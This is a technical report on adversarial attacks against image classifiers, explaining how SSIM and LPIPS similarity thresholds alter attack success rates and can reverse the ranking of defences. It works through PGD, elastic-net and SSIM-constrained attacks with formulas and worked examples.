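# Similarity thresholds for adversarial images and their effect on reported robustness

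## Adversarial images, defences and the measurement of similarity

An adversarial image is one that someone has deliberately altered so that a classifier mislabels it, even though the classifier labelled the original correctly. The classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that gives each image one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". The attacker usually makes small changes to many pixel values, and often calculates them from the network's parameters. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such attacks, gives a typical example. A network correctly labels a photograph of a robin with 98 per cent confidence. After each pixel is changed by at most 4/255 of the brightness range, the same network mislabels the bird, although a person sees no difference.

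Adversarial images are a concern for people who use vision systems in cars and clinics. Researchers also use them to measure a classifier's robustness, by attacking it and counting the failures. A defence's score therefore depends on the attack used, as Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. It also depends on what the evaluator counts as a successful attack. Evaluators usually count any attack that makes the classifier's answer wrong, even if the altered image is a smear or now shows something else. Hameed and György (2021), in *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks*, objected to this rule and proposed excluding altered images whose similarity to the original falls below a set threshold. Their experiments, like much of the work in this field, use MNIST, which contains greyscale images of handwritten digits (28×28 pixels), and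 CIFAR-10, which contains colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle (32×32 pixels).

### Counting successes

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified images for which the attack causes a misclassification. Robust accuracy is the share of all test images that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Suppose a classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right and an attack flips 450 of those. The attack success rate is 450/900, or 50 per cent, while robust accuracy is 450/1,000, or 45 per cent. In general

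$$\text{robust accuracy} = \text{clean accuracy} \times (1 - \text{attack success rate}),$$

where clean accuracy means accuracy on unaltered images. The two figures add up to one only for a classifier that makes no mistakes on clean images. *RobustBlack* (2024), a study of attacks on recent defences, prefers the attack success rate for this reason: robust accuracy mixes a classifier's resistance with how good it was to begin with. Denominators vary between papers, though. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a comparison of 15 attacks and 16 defences, divides by the number of correctly classified images, whereas Guo and colleagues divide by the total number of adversarial examples.

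Both figures are only as reliable as the attack used to measure them. A classifier is robust on an image only if it withstands every permitted change, and nobody can check them all for a network of realistic size. An attack therefore gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might succeed on images where this one failed.

The phrase "gets it wrong" is also ambiguous. Let $f(x)$ be the label the classifier gives to image $x$, and $c(x)$ the true label, which can be taken as the label a person would give. An evaluator might compare $f(x')$, the classifier's answer on the altered image $x'$, with the original's true label, $c(x)$, or with the altered image's true label, $c(x')$. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, observe that the choice hardly matters in practice, because small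 changes almost always leave the true label the same, so $c(x') = c(x)$. It matters a great deal when the changes are large. Suppose an attack repaints an aeroplane until it is recognisably a frog, and the classifier answers "frog". The attack has succeeded if the answer is compared with $c(x)$, but the classifier is right if it is compared with $c(x')$. Standard scoring uses $c(x)$ and relies on a limit on the size of the change to exclude such cases.

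### Two attacks: PGD and ENet

That limit is usually an Lp distance, a pixel-by-pixel measure of change. L1 sums the absolute changes over all pixels, L2 is the Euclidean distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel. The largest distance an attack may use is written ε. With pixel values from 0 to 1, common L∞ limits are 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, stays inside such a limit by construction. It starts at the original image or at a random point close by. It then computes the gradient of the loss, which is the number that training tries to make small, and reads off for each pixel whether a brighter or a darker value would raise it. Every pixel moves by a fixed amount α in the harmful direction. Any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value goes back to the edge of the permitted range, and the cycle repeats, often for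 20 steps or so. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right),$$

where $S$ is the set of permitted changes, $\Pi$ is the return to that set, $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters and $y$ is the correct label. (In practice the gradient comes from the current image $x^t$.)

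The elastic-net attack, ENet for short, has no ε at all. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), in *EAD*, designed it to minimise

$$c\,\ell(x') + \beta\,\|x'-x\|_1 + \|x'-x\|_2^2$$

with pixel values kept between 0 and 1. The term $\ell$ is positive while the correct label still has the highest score, and in its simplest form it drops to zero once a wrong label overtakes it. The other two terms are penalties on L1 and squared L2 distance. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the misclassification term and the L2 penalty together. After that comes a shrinking step, in which any pixel that has changed by β or less returns to its original value and every other pixel moves back by β. Small changes vanish, and what remains sits in fewer pixels. From all the iterations that fooled the classifier, the attack keeps the image with the least distortion.

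The result then depends on the constant $c$, which weighs misclassification against closeness. Hameed and György, following Chen and colleagues, start $c$ at 0.001, multiply it by ten after every failure until the attack works, and then narrow the range by repeated halving. They run nine rounds of 1,000 iterations for each image. The harder an image is to break, the less the distance penalties count, so the attack can succeed by distorting the image more. For attacks without a distortion limit, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a checklist for people who test defences, therefore recommends reporting the distortion and leaving out the success rate. As a sanity test, it also suggests checking that accuracy falls to the level of guessing once the permitted distortion is high. With an L∞ limit of 0.5, for example, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, and neither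 a classifier nor a person could then do better than guess.

### Adversarial training

The main defence is adversarial training: training a classifier on adversarial images made during training, so that it learns to resist them. Mądry and colleagues express it as a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation,

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

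The inner part is an attack that searches for the permitted change δ that increases the current network's loss the most. The outer part is ordinary training on the attacked images with their original labels. Because the network changes after every update, old adversarial images become less effective and PGD has to produce new ones throughout training, which takes a lot of computation. In 2017 the method gave an accuracy of more than 89 per cent on MNIST and 46 per cent on CIFAR-10 against the strongest attacks that Mądry and colleagues tried.

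Mądry and colleagues give a reason to expect that training against one attack will help against others. They ran PGD on five images from each of the two datasets, from 100,000 random starting points per image, and the final losses were tightly clustered with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would find points with much higher loss, so a network that withstands PGD should also withstand other gradient-based attacks. Weng and colleagues warn, however, that an adversarially trained network can still be fooled by attacks it was not trained on.

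The argument covers only changes inside $S$. ENet can produce images outside that region, and so can PGD when an evaluator raises ε above the value used in training. Neither result contradicts the conjecture, and whether either exposes a real weakness depends on what the images outside $S$ look like.

Adversarial training also assumes that every image in $S$ still fits its original label, since attacked images keep that label during training. Mądry and colleagues want $S$ to capture perceptual similarity. They take the L∞ region as a natural choice and name richer notions of similarity as a direction for later research.

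### Invisible changes and changes that keep the label

Papers often conflate two requirements under "perceptual similarity": that a person cannot see the change, and that a person can see it, perhaps easily, but still gives the picture its original label. Hameed and György take the second as the basic condition for an adversarial image and describe invisibility as a stricter version of it. An adversarial image is *valid* if people would still give it the original label, whether or not they can see the change.

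Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish changes that preserve an image's content from changes that people can't notice by asking what a real attacker would need. In their example, a pirate streams a pay-per-view boxing match past an automatic copyright filter. The pirate can crop the video, add a border or film a television screen, and viewers won't mind as long as they can follow the fight. The changes don't have to be hidden from the viewers, who know the stream is pirated. An attacker is much more constrained when the changes must go unnoticed by a person who can compare them with the original. Gilmer and colleagues complain that defence papers tend to assume this more constrained attacker without describing a situation in which one would exist.

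Before judging whether a similarity threshold is set correctly, an evaluator has to decide whether it is meant to keep changes invisible or only to preserve the image's label. A threshold strict enough to guarantee invisibility excludes many images that anyone could still label, which makes the defence look more robust than it is, while one that only preserves the label allows images with obvious blotches and streaks.

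Researchers have used Lp limits to stand in for both requirements. *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (2019) calls the assumption behind this ill-founded, because closeness in an Lp distance is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike. An image in *Latent Magic*, by Zheng (2023), shows that it is not necessary. Zheng altered a photograph by changing its compressed representation inside an image generator instead of editing it pixel by pixel. The alteration is almost imperceptible, although at least one pixel value moved by 0.82 of the full range, about 26 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit.

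A small L2 distance is not sufficient for two images to be similar. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, searched MNIST for pairs of different digits that lie close together and found a 7 and a 9 only 3.21 apart in L2. Moving all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3 towards mid-grey leaves it washed out but legible, yet puts it 8.4 from the original. The 9 is therefore closer to the 7 in L2 than a 7 faded in this way would be. L∞ handles this pair better, because at least one pixel differs by 0.996, and Goodfellow uses the comparison to argue for L∞ over the other norms.

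Choosing a better norm or a better ε does not remove the difficulty, and *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) explains why in general terms. For a given image, let ε* be the distance to the nearest image with a different true label. If the distance measure disagrees with human labels, some image farther away than ε* will still have the original label. A classifier trained to keep its answer constant only up to ε* may misclassify that image, while one trained to keep it constant beyond ε* will wrongly give the original label to an image whose true label has changed. No ε avoids both errors, so any remedy has to come from a distance measure that agrees more closely with human labels.

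### SSIM

The structural similarity index, SSIM, is the most common candidate. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) devised it in *Image Quality Assessment* to predict how good a compressed or otherwise degraded image looks, long before it was used in attacks on neural networks. They assumed that human vision is adapted to pick out structure, so a similarity measure should treat a change in overall brightness or contrast differently from a change in the pattern itself.

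SSIM compares three properties of two images $x$ and $y$: average brightness, contrast, and the correlation between the patterns that remain after allowing for both. With the standard settings the contrast and structure comparisons merge into a single fraction, and the formula becomes

$$\mathrm{SSIM} = \frac{C_1 + 2\,m_x m_y}{C_1 + m_x^2 + m_y^2} \times \frac{C_2 + 2\,s_{xy}}{C_2 + s_x^2 + s_y^2}.$$

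Here $m_x$ and $m_y$ are the mean pixel values, $s_x^2$ and $s_y^2$ are the variances, and $s_{xy}$ is the covariance, which is large when the two images are bright and dark in the same places. The left fraction is the luminance term, and the right fraction is the contrast-structure term. The constants keep the fractions stable when an image is nearly black or flat. For pixels in [0,1] they are $C_1 = 0.01^2 = 0.0001$ and $C_2 = 0.03^2 = 0.0009$, values that Wang and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary". Identical images score 1, and the score can drop below zero if the alteration swaps light and dark.

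The structural similarity index (SSIM) behaves differently from an Lp distance. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 in an image with mean 0.5 leaves the pattern unchanged, so the contrast-structure term is 1, and the luminance term is (2 × 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.0001) / (0.25 + 0.36 + 0.0001), or about 0.98. Suppose instead that the mean brightness stays the same and each pixel receives independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The covariance with the original then equals the original's variance, while the noisy image's variance is larger by 0.01. If the original has a standard deviation of 0.2, the contrast-structure term is (0.08 + 0.0009) / (0.04 + 0.05 + 0.0009), or about 0.89. For a flatter original with a standard deviation of 0.05, the same noise gives (0.005 + 0.0009) / (0.0025 + 0.0125 + 0.0009), or about 0.37.

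| Alteration | Root-mean-square change | Luminance term | Contrast-structure term | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness +0.1, original mean 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Noise of s.d. 0.1, original s.d. 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Noise of s.d. 0.1, original s.d. 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 |

The root-mean-square change is 0.1 in all three rows, so the L2 distance is also the same for images of equal size. If the noise adds or subtracts 0.1 at random, the L1 and L∞ distances match too (ignoring pixels that hit the ends of the range), and no Lp limit could distinguish the three cases. Their SSIM scores, however, range from nearly perfect to poor. The two noisy images score differently because SSIM depends on the size of the noise relative to the contrast already in the image, so an SSIM threshold will allow less noise on a misty landscape than on a chessboard.

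Wang and colleagues give a real example, in which they altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with a mean squared error of about 210 on the 0–255 scale. The brightened version scored 0.99, the version with stretched contrast 0.92, the one with scattered black and white specks 0.77, the blurred one 0.71 and the heavily JPEG-compressed one 0.69. In another experiment, they started from a noisy image with a score of 0.30 and searched for images with higher and lower scores at exactly the same squared error. The best scored 0.93 and kept the local structures of the original very well, while the worst scored −0.54 and had its contrast reversed in places.

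Adversarial images at nearly the same Lp distances from the original can also differ in how recognisable they are. Hameed and György print an MNIST 3 next to two successful attacks on it. The ENet image has L1, L2 and L∞ distances of 10.95, 2.69 and 1.0, and the digit is close to unrecognisable. The other image, from an attack built around SSIM, has distances of 10.88, 2.67 and 0.99, and is still recognisable as a 3. SSIM separates the two images where the Lp distances cannot, scoring the first 0.39 and the second 0.58. However, one digit proves little about SSIM in general, and studies with human judges have found many cases that it handles badly.

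SSIM scores from different papers may not be comparable, because the means and variances can be computed in different ways. Hameed and György compute them once over the whole image, and for colour images they average the scores of the three colour channels. Wang and colleagues preferred to slide an 11-by-11-pixel window, weighted towards its centre, across the image and average the scores from all positions, because both image content and damage vary from place to place. The two versions can give very different scores. For example, an image of mean 0.5 might have texture with a standard deviation of 0.2 in its left half and plain grey in its right half. With the noise from the example above added, its whole-image score is about 0.80. Windows on the left score about 0.89, but windows on the right score only about 0.08 because there is no structure there to preserve, and the average is roughly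 0.49. With a threshold of 0.7, the image would pass only under the whole-image version.

### LPIPS

Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) replaces these hand-made statistics with the internal features of a neural network. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, start from a network already trained for another task, typically recognising objects in photographs. They pass both images through it and, at several layers, record the activations, the numbers that describe which features the network has detected at each position. At each position, the method rescales the list of activations to length one, takes the difference between the two images, multiplies each feature by a weight and squares the result. Averaging over positions and adding up over features and layers gives the distance, which is 0 for identical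 images and larger for less similar ones. A similarity requirement therefore sets a *maximum* LPIPS, whereas with SSIM it sets a *minimum*. The weights are fitted to the choices of people who looked at an image patch with two distorted versions and picked the closer one. The full dataset holds 484,000 human judgments, and LPIPS matches human judgments in it more often than SSIM does.

LPIPS is itself a neural network, so adversarial attacks may fool it too. Zheng argues that an attack can disturb the features such a measure relies on, so that the distance no longer reflects what a person sees. This objection is strongest when the classifier under attack and the network inside the measure are the same or closely related. SSIM has no learned features to disturb, but an attacker who knows the formula can still aim for a high score.

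### What a similarity requirement could change

An evaluator can run an attack and then use a similarity score to exclude any adversarial image that is too far from its original. This report calls this threshold filtering. It can only lower the attack's success rate or leave it unchanged, so the defence looks at least as robust as before. The size of the benefit is hard to predict and may differ between defences. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) gives one reason to expect a difference. In a simplified model of classification, an ordinary classifier relies on many weak features that people ignore, so an attack can fool it by shifting those features without changing the label a person would give. A robust classifier relies on the same strong feature as a person does, so an attack can fool it only by changing that feature, which also changes the label a person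 would give.

If real networks behave like the model, images that no longer show the original object account for a larger share of the remaining failures in the best defences than in weaker ones, and conventional scoring underestimates the best defences' robustness. But a weak defence's score could also rise if the attack that broke it damaged the images more than necessary. How robust do defences look if these damaged images no longer count as successful attacks, and does their ranking change?

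## How a similarity threshold changes the arithmetic of success

Under a similarity threshold, an attack succeeds only if the classifier mislabels the altered image and that image is similar enough to its original. Let $S$ be the event that the classifier mislabels the image, and $Q_\zeta$ the event that the similarity score is at least ζ (zeta), say an SSIM of 0.7. The threshold changes the attack success rate from $P(S)$ to $P(S \text{ and } Q_\zeta)$.

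Robustness tests have always required, in some form, both a misclassification and a small change to the image. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines the usual success rate as the share of samples for which the classifier is wrong and the Lp distance is at most ε. Hameed and György use one formula for distance limits and similarity thresholds by treating negative Lp distance as a similarity score. PGD keeps every image within the ε region, so all of its images meet the distance condition, but it does not ensure that they meet an SSIM condition an evaluator adds afterwards.

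### Filtering can only remove successes

Any image that meets both conditions also meets the first one, and any image that scores at least 0.8 also scores at least 0.7. For a fixed set of attacked images and two thresholds $\zeta_1 < \zeta_2$, therefore,

$$P(S \text{ and } Q_{\zeta_2}) \le P(S \text{ and } Q_{\zeta_1}) \le P(S).$$

Reported success falls or stays level as the threshold rises. If a defence looks more robust after filtering, only the size of the change is informative, because filtering could hardly have made it look less robust.

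A similarity threshold can greatly reduce an attack's reported success rate. *FARE* (2026) describes a detector that accepts images from a certified image generator and rejects others. In one scenario, PGD with an L∞ limit of 0.025 got the detector to accept 77.64 per cent of the images it had at first rejected. LPIPS is a distance, so a threshold on it is a maximum. Counting only images with an LPIPS below 0.5 reduced the success rate to 58.10 per cent. The rate was 23.86 per cent at 0.25, 5.53 per cent at 0.1, and 0.67 per cent at 0.05, the limit used for the headline result. The paper concludes that higher success rates require progressively larger changes to the image. That is true of the images this attack produced, but ordinary PGD takes no account of LPIPS, so the figures don't establish how small a change could have been enough.

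### Why a filtered figure flatters the defence

A classifier is robust on an image *within the threshold* if no permitted alteration that scores at least ζ can fool it. A success that survives filtering proves that the classifier lacks this robustness, because the adversarial image is a counterexample. A discarded success shows only that one altered image was too damaged to meet the threshold. Other alterations of the same original may still fool the classifier and score at least ζ.

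Filtered robust accuracy is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy within the threshold. Robust accuracy under any attack is an upper bound, because the attack may miss some misclassifications. Filtering loosens the bound, because an attack can stop at a misclassified image that is too distorted to pass the threshold when further searching would have found one that passes. The filter then counts the attack as a failure, which overstates the strength of the defence.

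PGD is prone to this because the standard version keeps raising the loss after the label has flipped. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, found that successful attacks often need fewer than ten steps, with a median of three on an undefended network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They also note that the usual implementations in three public software libraries run every step without checking for success along the way. In a hypothetical 20-step attack, the classifier might first err at step 3, when the image has an SSIM of 0.85, and the remaining 17 steps might lower the SSIM to 0.65. A threshold of 0.7 would then count the attack as a failure, even though it had produced an acceptable adversarial image at step 3.

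Filtering afterwards does no harm when the attack has already minimised the quantity that the filter measures. In *Quantifying Perceptual Distortion of Adversarial Examples*, Jordan, Manoj and colleagues (2019) define a threat model as a rule that assigns to each image the set of altered images an attacker may use. Some attacks search for the smallest successful change and have no fixed limit. To fit these into the definition, Jordan and colleagues reject any result outside the permitted set. If the attack did find the closest adversarial image and that image is too far away, no other would have qualified, so rejecting it loses no valid success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* uses the same property. An evaluator can sort the results of a minimum-distance attack by distance and read off the success rate at every limit, whereas an attack that maximises the loss within a fixed limit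 needs new runs for new limits.

ENet and SSIM do not match in this way, because the closest image by ENet's mixture of L1 and L2 distance may not have the highest SSIM. PGD does not minimise any distance.

### Three ways to apply a threshold

The slack in the bound depends on how hard the evaluator looked for an acceptable adversarial image. For each original image $i$, let $q_i$ be the highest similarity score among all the adversarial images found for it, and treat $q_i$ as lower than any threshold if there are none. The filtered result is then

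$$R(\zeta) = \text{share of correctly classified images with } q_i < \zeta.$$

Anything that raises some of the $q_i$ lowers the apparent robustness and brings it closer to the truth.

Plain threshold filtering checks only the image the attack returned for each original. Best-iterate selection keeps the successful image most similar to the original from any step of the attack, so $q_i$ can only stay the same or go up. It needs hardly any extra computation, because the attack has already produced all of these images. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) describes a related fault called "silent success", in which the attack returns an image that the classifier gets right even though an earlier step had fooled it. A similarity threshold makes the fault more common, since the last image can now fool the classifier and still fail the threshold. The benchmark that Cinà and colleagues describe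 avoids the Lp version by recording the best perturbation found within the permitted computation, which many existing libraries don't do. Hameed and György applied best-iterate selection to SSIM under the name "SSIM-filtered", which is slightly confusing because the procedure recovers successes instead of discarding them.

Best-iterate selection can only choose among the images the attack produced along its path, which was guided by the loss alone. A threshold-constrained attack applies the similarity requirement during the search. For instance, *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) proposes one attack that returns the image to the permitted LPIPS range after each step, and another that uses a penalty that is zero inside that range. These attacks move an image that strays too far back toward the range and continue searching, whereas filtering would discard it.

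For a given attack the three quantities below stand in a fixed order:

$$P(\text{last image fools and passes}) \le P(\text{some step fools and passes}) \le P(\text{some permitted image fools and passes}).$$

Here "passes" means the image scores at least ζ. The right-hand quantity is what an ideal attacker limited to the threshold would achieve. An actual constrained attack may fall short of it, because a similarity requirement makes the search harder. On MNIST, Hameed and György found that ENet, which ignores SSIM, did slightly better than their basic SSIM attack once the required score rose above 0.8. Their other SSIM attack, which started from ENet's result and improved on it, did best. So a low success rate from a threshold-constrained attack doesn't establish robustness either. A careful evaluator would run several attacks and count an image as broken if any of them produced an acceptable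 adversarial version. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends this image-by-image accounting for attacks in general.

### Larger limits and weaker results

Jordan and colleagues point out that loosening a threat model cannot weaken the attack, since every image permitted under the stricter rule is still permitted under the looser one. Raising ε or lowering ζ enlarges the set of permitted images. Strictly, the claim holds only for the best possible attack. A real attack can get worse when more images are permitted, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* advises that an attack is probably flawed if its success rate ever drops as the permitted distortion grows.

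Filtered scores can fail this test even when PGD is working as designed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that PGD at ε = 8/255 fools a classifier on 500 of 1,000 images, and 480 of those pass the SSIM threshold. At 16/255 it fools the classifier on 800, but only 300 pass because the changes are larger. Filtered success drops from 48 to 30 per cent, so the defence appears to resist the larger attack better. But an attacker with a limit of 16/255 can also use any image within 8/255, including all 480 from the first run, so the best achievable success is at least 48 per cent. The drop occurs because PGD tends to make changes as large as the limit allows. Keeping the best image across both runs removes the drop, as does using an attack that takes the similarity score into account.

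### Two hypothetical defences

Evaluators also have to decide how to count the originals whose adversarial images they discard. They can count each one as a failed attack, which keeps it in the denominator of the success rate, or exclude it from the test. Evaluators do not always report which they did, and the choice can change which of two defences scores better.

Suppose two defences, A and B, each classify 1,000 images correctly. An attack fools A on 600 of them, but 150 of the resulting adversarial images fall below the similarity threshold and are discarded. The same attack fools B on 500, and 20 are discarded. A later attack that is constrained to meet the threshold finds acceptable adversarial versions for 120 of the 150 images discarded for A and 10 of the 20 discarded for B.

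| How the evaluator counts | Share of images on which A holds | Share of images on which B holds | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every misclassification is a success | 400/1,000 = 40% | 500/1,000 = 50% | B |
| Low-similarity successes count as failed attacks | 550/1,000 = 55% | 520/1,000 = 52% | A |
| Low-similarity successes leave the denominator | 400/850 = 47.1% | 500/980 = 51.0% | B |
| The attack respects the threshold | 430/1,000 = 43% | 510/1,000 = 51% | B |

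A leads only in the second row, where filtering discounts 130 more failures for A than for B, enough to overcome B's original lead of 100. The last row suggests that A's lead comes mostly from the attack damaging images more than it needed to. This happened with 120 of the 150 images, and a more careful attacker would have beaten A on them anyway. Under the model at the end of the previous section, A's lead would instead suggest that A is the better defence and that the attack had to wreck the images to beat it.

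Without the constrained attack, an evaluator can still put bounds on each defence's robustness. If the original attack found every possible misclassification, and the constrained attack has to stay within the same Lp limit, then A's true robustness within the threshold lies between 40 and 55 per cent, depending on how many of the 150 images have an acceptable adversarial version. B's lies between 50 and 52 per cent. The ranges overlap, so filtering alone cannot rank the two. B is ahead whenever a constrained attack succeeds on at least 31 more of the filtered-out images for A than for B. The range widens as a filter removes more successes, so the defences that gain most from filtering have the least certain filtered scores.

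### What leaving images out assumes

Dropping the discarded images looks like the neutral choice, since it seems to count them neither for nor against the defence. In effect it guesses their outcome. Let $n$ be the number of correctly classified images, $s$ the number of successes and $r$ the number of successes below the threshold. The two rules give

$$\frac{n-s+r}{n} \quad \text{(counted as failed attacks)} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{n-s}{n-r} \quad \text{(left out)}.$$

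The second score is never larger than the first, because subtracting the same number from the top and bottom of a fraction below one makes it smaller. It equals the score that would result if a constrained attack succeeded on the discarded images at the same rate as the original attack did on the rest. For A that rate is 450/850, or 53 per cent, so the constrained attack would have to succeed on about 79 of the 150 discarded images. Nothing in the data supports this assumption. The discarded images might be easier to break than average, since the classifier erred on all of them, or harder, since breaking them took so much damage. The second score is therefore neither an upper nor a lower bound on robustness within the threshold. A's 47.1 per cent is too high if the constrained attack succeeds on 120 of the discarded images and too low if it succeeds on none.

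Leaving low-similarity successes out of the calculation also gives odd results when an attack always succeeds. ENet fooled Hameed and György's MNIST classifier on every image, so robustness would stay at 0 per cent as the threshold rose, until every adversarial image had been excluded. Robustness would then be undefined, because the denominator would be zero.

Some evaluators might go further and drop every altered image below the threshold, including those the classifier got right. They would then be reporting the conditional rate $P(S \mid Q_\zeta)$, and the inequalities above don't apply to it. If 200 of the 400 failed attacks on A had also left low-similarity images, the attack success rate would be 450/650, or 69 per cent, and A would look weaker than it did at the unfiltered 60 per cent. Failed attacks that leave damaged images are common enough for this to matter. In the same MNIST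 experiment, about 30 per cent of PGD's images scored below 0.6, but PGD fooled the classifier on only 7 per cent, so most of the low-similarity images came from failed attacks.

A filtered score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the evaluator counted the discarded images and whether the attack adapted to the threshold. Clean accuracy also matters, because all the shares above are of correctly classified images and a difference in clean accuracy can change the ranking again.

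### A reversal in published figures

Rankings do flip in practice. In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested decision models, which are neural networks that pick an answer from a list of options supplied with each task. They edited the task text to fool one such model, Jev, and then tried the same edits on five others. Two separate language models also answered each edited task, and an edit passed the check only if both still gave the original answer. The check tests whether the label survived and uses no similarity score, but the arithmetic is the same. The paper reports success rates with and without the check, using the same denominator for both. The first two columns below are 100 minus those rates, and the last column applies the formula for leaving images out.

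| Model | No check | Edits that fail the check count as failed attacks | Tasks with only failing edits left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosun | 61.1% | 77.5% | 73.1% |
| OpenJEV | 54.6% | 87.2% | 81.0% |
| AutoTrust | 51.2% | 87.5% | 80.4% |
| KEV | 50.9% | 80.0% | 71.8% |
| Liquid D1 | 48.1% | 80.5% | 71.2% |

Bosun is the most robust of the five models without the similarity check and the least robust with it. On 58 per cent of the tasks where some edit fooled Bosun, at least one successful edit passed the check, compared with 26 per cent for AutoTrust. Leaving tasks out puts Bosun third and swaps OpenJEV and AutoTrust at the top. The edits were built to fool a different model and were final before the check. Nobody tried to replace the rejected ones, so all the figures with the check are loose upper bounds on robustness, and the 0.3-point gap between AutoTrust and OpenJEV is far too small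 to rank them.

The choice of ζ can also change how defences rank. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) reports this effect for ordinary distance limits. When ε moved beyond its customary L2 value on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences shifted by at least five places. The paper argues for reporting robustness over the whole range of limits, using the smallest distance at which any attack in a pool succeeded on each image. An evaluator can do the same for similarity by recording $q_i$ for every image and plotting $R(\zeta)$. The paper also warns that high robust accuracy may reflect a strong defence or only a weak attack. A weak attack becomes a more likely explanation at the strict end of the similarity curve, because few attacks have searched for adversarial images there.

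## Attacks designed to stay above a similarity threshold

A threshold-constrained attack has to make the classifier mislabel an image while keeping the image similar enough to the original. These aims usually conflict, and these attacks differ mainly in what they do when an image reaches the similarity limit. Hameed and György designed their attack around SSIM, for an attacker who knows the classifier's parameters and can therefore compute gradients.

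### The margin loss and the SSIM constraint

A classifier gives every label a score and answers with the highest-scoring one. Let $z_k(x')$ be the score of label $k$ for the altered image $x'$, and let $y$ be the correct label. The attack tries to minimise the margin loss

$$\ell(x') = c\,\max\left(0,\; z_y(x') - \max_{k \ne y} z_k(x') + K\right).$$

The difference between the two scores is the correct label's lead over the highest-scoring wrong label. If an image of a 3 scores 5.0 as a "3" and 3.5 as an "8", the lead is 1.5, and the gradient shows which pixel changes would shrink it fastest. Once a wrong label leads by the margin $K$, the loss is zero and distorting the image further can't reduce it. Hameed and György set $K$ to 0, so the narrowest misclassification is enough. The constant $c$ weights the loss relative to the similarity requirement, SSIM(x, x′) ≥ ζ.

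Attackers often turn such a requirement into a penalty and minimise it together with the loss. This is easiest when the similarity measure is concave, which means that an image halfway between two others scores at least the average of their scores. SSIM is not concave. For a plain grey original with brightness 0.1, an identical image scores 1 and a plain grey image with brightness 0.9 scores 0.22. The image halfway between them, with brightness 0.5, would have to score at least 0.61, but it scores only 0.38. SSIM also falls about ten times as steeply at brightness 0.2 as at 0.9, so a penalty on low SSIM would correct the mildly altered image strongly and the badly altered one only weakly.

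### Two limits in place of one

A mathematical analysis of SSIM that Brunet, Vrscay and Wang published in 2011 provides a way round this. SSIM is the product of the luminance term, $S_1$, and the contrast-structure term, $S_2$. On suitable regions, $-S_1$ and $-S_2$ are each quasi-convex, so if two images both score at least 0.9 on one of the terms, any blend of them does too. The grey images above meet this weaker condition, because the halfway image's score of 0.38 is still higher than the lower of the two end scores. A product of two such terms can fail to meet it, so Hameed and György replaced the single constraint on SSIM with separate constraints, $S_1 \ge \zeta_1$ and $S_2 \ge \zeta_2$.

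Both limits have simple shapes. The limit on $S_1$ keeps the average brightness within an interval. For $S_2$, subtract each image's average brightness so that only its pattern remains, and call the original's pattern $v$ and the altered image's pattern $u$. With $n$ pixels and an original of variance $s_x^2$, the condition $S_2 \ge \zeta_2$ rearranges to

$$\frac{1}{n}\left\|u - \frac{v}{\zeta_2}\right\|^2 \le s_x^2\left(\frac{1}{\zeta_2^2} - 1\right) + C_2\left(\frac{1}{\zeta_2} - 1\right).$$

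This is a ball, much like an ordinary L2 limit, but it is centred on a slightly higher-contrast copy of the original, and its radius depends on the original's contrast. With $\zeta_2 = 0.9$, the radius is a root-mean-square change of 0.097 per pixel for an original with a standard deviation of 0.2, and 0.026 for one with a standard deviation of 0.05.

Hameed and György write the requirements as four constraints. With $m$ and $m'$ for the average brightness of the original and the altered image, and $s_{xx'}$ for their covariance, these are

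$$g_1 = \zeta_1 - S_1 \le 0, \qquad g_2 = \zeta_2 - S_2 \le 0,$$
$$g_3 = -2mm' - C_1 \le 0, \qquad g_4 = -2s_{xx'} - C_2 \le 0.$$

The constraints $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the similarity limits, while $g_3$ and $g_4$ define the regions where $-S_1$ and $-S_2$ are quasi-convex. Brightness is never negative, so $g_3$ always holds. An image violates $g_4$ if its pattern is clearly the reverse of the original's, with light areas where the original is dark. Such an image also violates $g_2$ for any positive $\zeta_2$, so $g_4$ affects the search only while the image already violates $g_2$.

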